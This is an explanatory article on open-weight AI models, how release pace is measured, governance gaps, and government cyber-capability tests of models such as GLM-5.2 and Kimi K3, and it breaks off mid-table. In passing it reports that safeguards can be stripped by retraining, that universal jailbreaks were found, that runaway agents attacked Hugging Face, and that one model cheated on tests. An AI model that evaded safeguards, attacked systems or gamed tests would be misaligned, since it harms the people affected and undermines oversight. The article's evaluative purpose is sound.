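# Will open-weight AI models keep being released at an accelerating pace, and can governance keep up?

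## Open-weight models and the claim that they outpace governance

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights the public can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Companies in China, France and the United States publish such models, which compete with models that they or their rivals keep on private servers. Supporters say this spreads the technology to people who could never afford to develop it. Critics worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, and some add that new models now arrive faster than laws and safety tests can keep up.

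The files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released for download on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. Hardly anyone will run it at home, but companies, universities and government agencies can, as can hosting firms that sell access to others.

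### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Users can reach a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a licensed host, and they never receive the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides model access into seven levels. At the closed end are models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models available only through a single app, models that other companies' software can query, and models that customers can adjust without holding the weights. The open part of the scale begins with downloadable weights, as in Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with limits on use and then with none.

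Open source, as programmers use the term, describes only the far end of that scale. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), distinguishes it from open weights because nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training data and code. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that releasing only the weights amounts to "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot see what went into the model or why it behaves as it does. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, uses "open source" more loosely, explaining that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. The looser usage matters little for the argument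 about governance, since the weights are what a person needs to run or change a model.

Downloadable models can still come with legal conditions. Very large operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use Kimi K3.1 Pro. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Alibaba released a small version of Qwen3.8 under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive one. It is unclear how much such terms bind anyone. The law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. Licences probably restrain few users other than companies with lawyers and assets to lose.

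### Why a release is permanent

In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make the American developer Anthropic take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. The order could work because Anthropic was able to shut the models down. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have shut down Anthropic's own service but not the copies other people had already downloaded.

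Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a model's file, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Flaws are also harder to correct in open-weight models. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Products that others have built on the old version keep its faults.

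Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and operators of closed models add filters and watch for abuse. Anyone with the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The Centre for Future Generations reports in a separate article that this takes little expertise or money, and that thousands of altered models without safeguards are already on Hugging Face. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often miss the change. Developers have begun to make models more resistant to tampering. OpenAI reported that deliberately retrained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high-risk capability. However, Bengio and colleagues list how well such defences work in the real world among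 the main gaps in the evidence.

Permanence is also a large part of the appeal. Landay takes the shutdown of Anthropic's models as a preview of how access to closed AI could become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, at users' expense. An organisation with its own copy of a model would keep its access. It can also keep sensitive data in-house and adapt the model to a minority language that large companies would ignore. RedMonk reports that when runaway OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

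Whether a release does harm on balance depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging each model this way can mislead, because a series of releases that each add an acceptable risk can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted.

### From Llama to a mostly Chinese open frontier

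Early AI developers often published weights without much debate. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, was released with its weights, as was OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, citing concerns that included spam and offensive output, but released it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. As the money in AI grew, selling access became more attractive, and by 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, it was unusual for a large American tech company to give away weights. Llama was not open source, because Meta attached restrictive licence terms and withheld the training code.

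DeepSeek published the weights of a strong model around Christmas 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks (standardised tests of what models can do). By the end of that month, Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, had lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. By August 2025 a Qwen model was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. That same month OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

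Meta moved the other way, releasing Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 with a promise to release the weights at some later date. In September, RedMonk found that the year's largest and best open-weight models were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max led the group that summer. Chinese models also made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, according to the platform's data as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026). Downloads are a poor guide to capability, because a small, old model that thousands of automated systems fetch every day will have more downloads than a very large model that few can run.

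The pattern has exceptions on both sides. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Three months after announcing that it would open Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba previewed the model's successor with no stated plan to publish its weights, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews.

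### CFG's argument

CFG dated its report 30 July 2025, before most of the 2026 models existed, and reissued it as a preprint in February 2026. Özcan and colleagues do not set their case out as a formal argument, but it comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers are releasing capable models at an accelerating pace.
2. The forces that lead them to publish weights will last.
3. Governance is slow, and it is fragmented: rules and safety tests differ between countries and companies, with no common standard for releasing weights.
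4. So governance falls further behind.

CFG's first premise is that the pace of advanced releases "continues to accelerate dramatically". Its evidence is a sequence of releases from the first half of 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek released comparable models, one closed and one open. OpenAI and Anthropic then pulled ahead with new closed models, and by the end of May an update to R1 had brought DeepSeek close again. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was close behind, but weak evidence of acceleration, which would require shorter intervals between releases or larger improvements. Half a year is too short to establish either. The claim also covers closed and open models together. CFG's other figures have a similar weakness. For example, the more than 200,000 text-generation models then on Hugging Face had accumulated over years, and the total doesn't show how fast they were being added.

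The second premise is a hedged forecast. Some developers believe in open science. Others want to make a rival's product cheap, create demand for something else they sell, or have outsiders find flaws that internal testing missed. National ambitions also favor open release, most clearly in China and in France, where Mistral's openness serves a policy of technological sovereignty. But Özcan and colleagues say this support could fail if the Chinese government came to disapprove of giving away strategic technology, or if the United States encouraged open release only up to some level of capability and guarded more capable models.

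For the third premise, they review the rules in each jurisdiction as of mid-2025. The European Union had the AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code of practice. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, which left voluntary guidelines. China's rules for generative AI dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain had an institute that tested advanced models but no law aimed at open weights. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI for the public, but the United States and Britain did not.

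Company practice also varied. CFG's main example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as possibly giving serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whose weights it kept private. DeepSeek published its updated R1 with minimal constraints, though Özcan and colleagues call R1 the more capable of the two on aggregate benchmarks. That ranking is uncertain. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, Opus 4 scores 143.4 and R1 scores 142.2, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely. Neither the ECI nor the index Özcan and colleagues use measures help with weapons, as CFG partly acknowledges. The example still supports the more modest claim that two companies treated broadly similar models in opposite ways, with no common standard for judging which was right.

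"Slow" and "fragmented" are separate complaints about governance, because a government that acts alone can move quickly. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports two such moves that became public in a single week of October 2026. China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier AI models (the most capable ones) abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Neither move took years of negotiation, but each made the rules more fragmented internationally. Fragmentation may be the worse problem for open weights, because a model published under the loosest rules is also available in countries with stricter ones.

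Accelerating releases are neither necessary nor sufficient for governance to fall behind. If models improve faster than institutions adapt, institutions fall behind even when the pace is steady, and acceleration only makes this happen sooner. Acceleration is not sufficient because its effect depends on the type of governance. A law that places duties on every model above some threshold does not need rewriting each time a company releases another one, but a testing institute that must examine each model separately has more work with every release. Anyone arguing that governance cannot keep up therefore needs to specify which part has to keep up, and with what.

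The claim also assumes that falling behind is harmful. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when a release cannot be undone. They propose granting openness in tiers, according to demonstrated safety. Many companies are concerned about acting too early instead. When the US administration floated a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others warned in an open letter against "premature restrictions", and 235 companies had signed within about a week. In the signatories' view, a government that has not yet acted may be right to wait.

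### Three measures of pace

People who say that open-weight releases are speeding up can mean any of three things.

One measure is the release count, the number of open-weight models that developers publish in a given period. It means very little without a stated level of capability. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of open models, while RedMonk tracks 96 models and classes about half of them as open in some fashion. Another tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, follows 324 open models, of which only 23, about 7%, beat every open model before them.

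The second measure tracks the open frontier, which is the highest capability that any open-weight model has reached by a given date. Its growth can be expressed in ECI points per year. The frontier rises only when a new model exceeds the previous best, so even a hundred releases may not change it.

The third measure is lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Lag is different from the gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the lag had averaged four months and the gap 8 points.

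If both frontiers rise in straight lines at the same speed, a simple formula connects the two:

gap = growth per year × lag in years

Take an invented case in which both frontiers rise 15 points a year and open models arrive six months late. The gap is 15 × 0.5, or 7.5 points. Now let both speed up to 20 points a year while the lag stays at six months. The gap widens to 10 points, although open models are no later than they were. An observer who watches only the gap would conclude that open developers are dropping back. One who watches the open frontier would see it accelerate by a third, and one who measures lag would report no change. The release count could meanwhile double or halve without affecting any of this, so long as the record-setting models still came out on schedule. (Real frontiers climb in steps, with each new model, so actual figures obey the formula only roughly.)

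The release count determines how much work falls to anyone who has to examine models one at a time. The faster the open frontier grows, the sooner a fixed test or legal threshold goes out of date. Lag matters most for preparation time, the period when a hazardous capability exists in closed models but not yet in open-weight ones, and software makers can repair weaknesses or health agencies can build defences. General lag only approximates that period, because open models may catch up sooner in one field than in another. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, longer than the general average.

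In the invented case, acceleration still leaves defenders with six months of warning, but a test revised once a year now falls 20 points behind between revisions instead of 15. A steady gap between the two scores can be worse for defenders. If both frontiers rise at 20 points a year and the gap stays at 7.5 points, the lag shrinks from six months to four and a half, and defenders lose about six weeks of preparation.

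## Whether open-weight releases have been speeding up

Open-weight models have improved quickly since 2023, but there is little evidence that the pace is accelerating. The best open-weight score on the ECI rose by about 14 points a year both before and after the end of 2024. New models beat the previous best open-weight score most often in 2024. The lag behind closed models shrank between 2023 and 2025 but seems to have grown again in early 2026.

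The best data for testing CFG's first premise is a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 alongside its estimate of the lag. It lists release dates and terms of access for several hundred models, and ECI scores for those with results on enough benchmarks.

### Release counts

The number of models on Hugging Face, which is in the hundreds of thousands, is a poor measure of how often something new appears. People who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) usually upload the result as a separate model. Others upload compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Developers also publish one design in several sizes. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, for example, it also published smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had distilled from R1 (trained on R1's outputs). Epoch AI lists three of these. A count of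 uploads would therefore have included at least four new models, although only R1 advanced the open frontier.

Derivatives do sometimes matter. In July 2023, Meta's Llama 2-70B set an open record of 113.1 on the ECI. Two days later, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2-70B that scored 116.4.

The trend depends heavily on which minimum level of capability one chooses. These figures come from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's table:

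| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 28 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New open records | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Open-weight models within 5 points of the open record at release | 8 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Developers of those models | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Open-weight models scoring above the original GPT-4 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 5 |
| Open frontier at end of period (ECI) | 117.7 | 133.1 | 146.5 | 151.6 |
| Average gap to the closed frontier (ECI points) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

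Counting only the open-weight models that reach a fixed score, such as the 126 points of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, makes releases appear to speed up sharply. No open-weight model reached that score in 2023, seven did in 2024 and 19 did in 2025, mainly because the frontier moved past GPT-4. By 2025 every open-weight model with a score was above GPT-4, including some that were far from the best.

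The trend is different if the minimum rises with the open frontier. The number of models within 5 points of the open record doubled between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 12 in 2025. Five more came out in the first five months of 2026, about the same rate as in 2025.

By these counts, a testing institute that examined only models near the open frontier would have had no more models to test in 2025 than in 2024, while a legal threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would have covered far more.

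The counts for recent years are probably too low, because new models often lack enough benchmark results for a score. Five open-weight models from 2026 have no score in the table, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The table also lists two Alibaba models from February 2026 only in hosted form, and adding them would raise that year's count from five to seven. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b misses the 5-point cut-off by 0.02 points, and including it would add a fifth developer for 2025, the only American one. The apparent fall after 2024 may therefore not be real. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that releases of strong open-weight models are accelerating.

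The number of new records depends less on the choice of cut-off. There were five in 2023 (counting Meta's first LLaMA, the earliest open-weight model to hold the top score), eight in 2024 and four in 2025. There were three in 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.1, whose terms of access are blank in the table. The 2026 data cover only five months, so the fairest comparison is with the same months of earlier years, which had one record in 2023, three in 2024 and two in 2025.

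The open frontier set eight records in 2024 and four in 2025, but its total gain fell only a little, from 15.4 points to 13.3. The average gain per record grew from 1.9 points to 3.3.

The group of companies setting these records has also narrowed. Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Alibaba all held the open record at some point in 2024. Since DeepSeek-V3 took it on 26 December 2024, Chinese developers have set every record, eight in a row. The terms of record-setting models have also loosened. Epoch AI classes only one of the five from 2023 as free of restrictions on use, but all four from 2025.

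Counting only the strongest models leaves out small models that set no record but can still bring an older level of capability to a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. For a risk that depends on how many people can run a model privately, those releases may matter more than another record-setting model that needs a server.

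### Growth of the open frontier

The simplest test for acceleration is to divide the period in two and compare the rates of growth. Llama 2-70B scored 113.1 in July 2023, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026:

- July 2023 to December 2024: 20.0 points in 1.44 years, or 13.9 points a year
- December 2024 to April 2026: 18.5 points in 1.31 years, or 14.1 points a year

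Growth looks steady here because the period is divided at DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.9, 25 days later, and the gain from V3 to R1 accounts for more than a third of the growth in the second half. If the period is divided at R1 instead, growth averages 17.7 points a year before and 9.4 after. From the updated R1 of May 2025, which scored 142.2, to Kimi K2.6, it averages about 10.5 points a year.

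R1 was a reasoning model, which DeepSeek had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, when o1-mini raised the closed frontier from 130.0 to 136.7. The two jumps were almost the same size, about 6.7 points, and came about four months apart. A new technique seems to have raised each frontier once, which is different from sustained acceleration, although more such techniques could arrive.

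The timing of its evidence helps explain why CFG saw acceleration. That evidence came from the first half of 2025, and the open frontier rose by 9.1 points between 1 January and 28 May of that year, compared with 6.7 points over the same dates in 2024 and 5.1 in 2026.

These rates are imprecise. Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so if DeepSeek-V3's score is right, growth between the two models could be anywhere from about 12 to 20 points a year. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since models tested on the same benchmarks tend to share the same errors, but growth could still have moderately sped up or slowed down without it showing in the data.

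Old scores also change when new benchmark results come in. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, the updated R1 scored 139.6 and Moonshot's first Kimi K2 scored 134.8. By May 2026 those scores had risen to 142.2 and 140.6, though the models had not changed. The increase in R1's score is more than a quarter of the gap between R1 and Kimi K2.6, so part of the apparent slowdown since May 2025 comes from R1's score being revised upward.

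Calling growth steady assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at 115 as at 150, and nobody can check that directly. Benchmarks that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, so the index has to combine results from different tests. The scores can support only the weaker claim that there is no sustained acceleration on this scale.

The series also ends before Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro. To keep gaining 14 points a year after Kimi K2.6, open-weight models would have needed to reach a score of about 159 by early November 2026. A score well above that would be the first good evidence of acceleration since R1.

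### How Epoch AI measures lag

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the frontier on every day from 1 January to 28 May. The method has four steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available on that day.
2. Draw a random sample from the full set of benchmark results, allowing the same result to come up more than once, and recalculate every model's score. Repeat this many times. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much they depend on which results happened to be available.
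3. Compare the open-weight model with each earlier record holder within each of these samples. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, treat it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that the open-weight one had caught up with. The number of days since then is that day's lag.

Open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the whole period. The 5% rule favors open models, since one can score below an older closed model in 94% of the samples and still count as level with it. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

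Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. On the day of its release, 20 April 2026, its score of 151.6 was higher than anything the frontier had reached before Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule its lag was therefore about five months. Now suppose that it beat Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at 153.5 and 154.2, in at least 5% of the samples, but failed against GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February at 155.9. The lag under the 5% rule would be only two and a half months. (Epoch AI does not publish the individual comparisons, so this second figure is just an illustration.)

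Lag also grows by a day for every day that passes without a stronger open-weight model. The gap can narrow or widen abruptly when new models come out. It fell to 6.0 points when Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026, climbed to 9.5 by 5 March as closed developers released new models, and fell back to 6.1 with Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap went back up to 7.8. An average over several months is harder to manipulate than a single date, which can be chosen to show open models either catching up or falling behind.

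The average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, seems too large for a lag of four months. In Epoch AI's table the closed frontier rose by about 16 points a year between June 2024 and April 2026. With a round figure of 15, the formula that connects gap and lag gives:

8 points ÷ 15 points a year = 0.53 years, or about 6.4 months

This is close to the stricter rule's result. At 15 points a year, four months of growth would produce a gap of only 5 points, so the 5% rule in effect gives open models an allowance of about 3 points. The rule is also most lenient toward models with the fewest benchmark results, because their scores are widely scattered, which makes it easier to win 5% of the comparisons.

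Six months is therefore the better central estimate of how far behind open models were in early 2026. Four months is still a useful estimate for someone preparing for a hazardous capability who would rather assume too little time than too much.

### Whether the lag has changed

The later estimate of four months doesn't establish that the lag has grown, because it is well within the range Epoch AI reported in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and gave three months as the rounded headline figure.

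The two estimates also use different averages. The earlier one averages the time between the two frontier lines across ECI levels, while the later one averages the gap across days. An ECI level that open models passed quickly counts as much as any other in the earlier estimate but hardly affects the later one, so a difference of half a month between them means very little.

The earlier average covers very different cases. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, though Epoch AI counted them as level when DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after Sonnet's release. Open models then stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

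The gaps of 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026 are not directly comparable, because the scale changed between those dates. Epoch AI described the earlier gap as similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those models were about 6 points apart in the table it published then, but less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 table.

Scores from a single edition avoid this problem. The daily gap calculated from the May 2026 table averaged 12.4 points in 2023 (from GPT-4's release in March), 6.3 in 2024 and 5.3 in 2025. It averaged 8.1 in the first five months of 2026, in line with Epoch AI's own figure. The gap therefore narrowed for about two years, then partly widened again.

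The gap widened most between mid-November 2025 and early March 2026, when the closed frontier rose from 150.2 to 157.7 and the open frontier rose from 145.8 to 148.2. Kimi K2.6 narrowed the gap in April. This is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because five months is a short period and a single strong release can change the average considerably, but it does count against the idea that open models are steadily catching up.

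The most recent figures may also change as more models are scored. At the end of October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was the updated R1, about 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that this gap was probably overstated because newer open models did not yet have enough results. Once Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025 had a score, the gap for that same date shrank to 4.4 points.

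Something similar could happen to the 2026 figures, though probably on a smaller scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most obvious missing model, came out on 24 April, so its score could affect only the last five weeks of the period.

### Doubts about public benchmarks

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimates may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. One is that open-weight models tend to do worse, relative to closed ones, on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. A plausible explanation is that open developers work harder at raising their scores on public tests. They can do this without cheating. Choosing training data that resembles the tests, or keeping whichever version of a model scores best, can raise the score above what the model's general ability would justify.

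Tuning models to public benchmarks affects the size of the gap more clearly than the rate of growth. If every open-weight model since 2023 had gained the same 3 points from tuning, the open frontier would appear 3 points too high throughout, but its measured growth would be correct. If developers have tuned their models more heavily each year, real growth has been slower than the growth in scores. Tuning would hide a real acceleration only if open developers had become less interested in public benchmarks, which seems unlikely while leaderboards bring them so much attention.

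The other reason is that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The ECI covers only models with enough public results, so the true closed frontier may be higher than the measured one. This would lengthen preparation time, but only if the company told the people who needed to prepare. For example, six extra months would not help a software maker that hasn't been told a rival's unreleased model can find flaws in its products.

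New or unusual tests offer a partial check, because developers have had less opportunity to train for them. In September 2026 Epoch AI published results from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Sixty photographs are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the lag in visual reasoning may not predict the lag in writing or programming. But the result is close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for cyber capabilities in October, and both are closer to the stricter estimate of the general lag than to the headline figure of four months.

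## How soon open-weight models gain hazardous capabilities

In 2026, open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models roughly four to eight months after the closed models came out. They caught up sooner at exploiting a single software flaw than at carrying an attack through a whole network. The lag in biology is much less certain, because testers have published little about the newest open-weight models' capabilities in that field.

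### Preparation time

Preparation time, the head start defenders get before a hazardous capability reaches open-weight models, differs by capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, estimated it for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

A developer can improve a single skill quickly, and the average lag may not show it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, and Z.ai attributes the newer model's cyber skills to further training on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in government tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working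 attack. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the second is the company's own, but a regulator watching general scores could easily miss a jump of that size.

Defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic let Firefox's developers use an early version of its closed model Mythos Preview, and the April 2026 release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities they had found with it. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

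In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, when they were still unprotected.

The time available to prepare is shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models, because telling software makers and installing fixes both take up some of it. Suppose a closed model gains a capability on 1 January and an open-weight model gains it on 1 July. If the closed model's developer tells software makers on 1 March, and users take a month to install the fixes, software makers have only three of the six months to write them.

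Attackers may also get hazardous help from closed models before open-weight models catch up. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is a smaller problem than public weights because closed developers can patch jailbreaks.

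### AISI's two kinds of test

AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, released in June. Each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

Its 70 narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out how a program functions without its source code. A data analyst with little security knowledge could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually take an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

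The other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

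GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even at release. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on whole attacks.

A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. In a simplified case, a model that gets one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds 95% of the time finishes the chain in about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). At 90% per step, it finishes in only 3%. Two models could therefore perform almost equally well on narrow tasks but very differently on a range. This is only part of the explanation, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. AISI says the results cannot show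 whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop to four or five months on narrow tasks looks meaningful because it falls outside that range. The evidence of a shorter lag on whole attacks is weaker, because almost seven months is within the range and V4-Pro's lag may have been as long as those of earlier models. AISI ran the 2025 tests internally and has published only the range, which makes the trend harder to check.

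The gap in general capabilities, as measured by the ECI, widened in early 2026, so if the cyber lag did shrink, it moved in the opposite direction. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### CAISI's assessments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reached nearly the same answer with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as level with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall capabilities as level with those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

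CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time (odds of ten to one).

Although GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, it was still far behind the summer's best closed models. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage of an attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so these scores are not the percentage of attacks each model completed.

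AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20.

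Safeguards did little to restrain any of these models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when AISI asked again. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in CAISI's tests it never refused to develop an attack step by step. Users of open-weight models can remove safeguards anyway, so these results matter mainly because they show that many attackers would not need to remove them.

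### Whether the estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree

In an estimate published in October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months. That is longer than the four months CAISI found for GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.3 is the stronger model.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that Anthropic counted complete attacks on ExploitBench and found 50 in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. Mythos Preview dates from April and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag on this test is between four and five months. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in presenting open ones as dangerous, but Z.ai's own score of 54% is also close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

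The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks, each with several dependent stages. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which puts the lag at about eight months. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models have since completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

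| Tester | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Whole attacks | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
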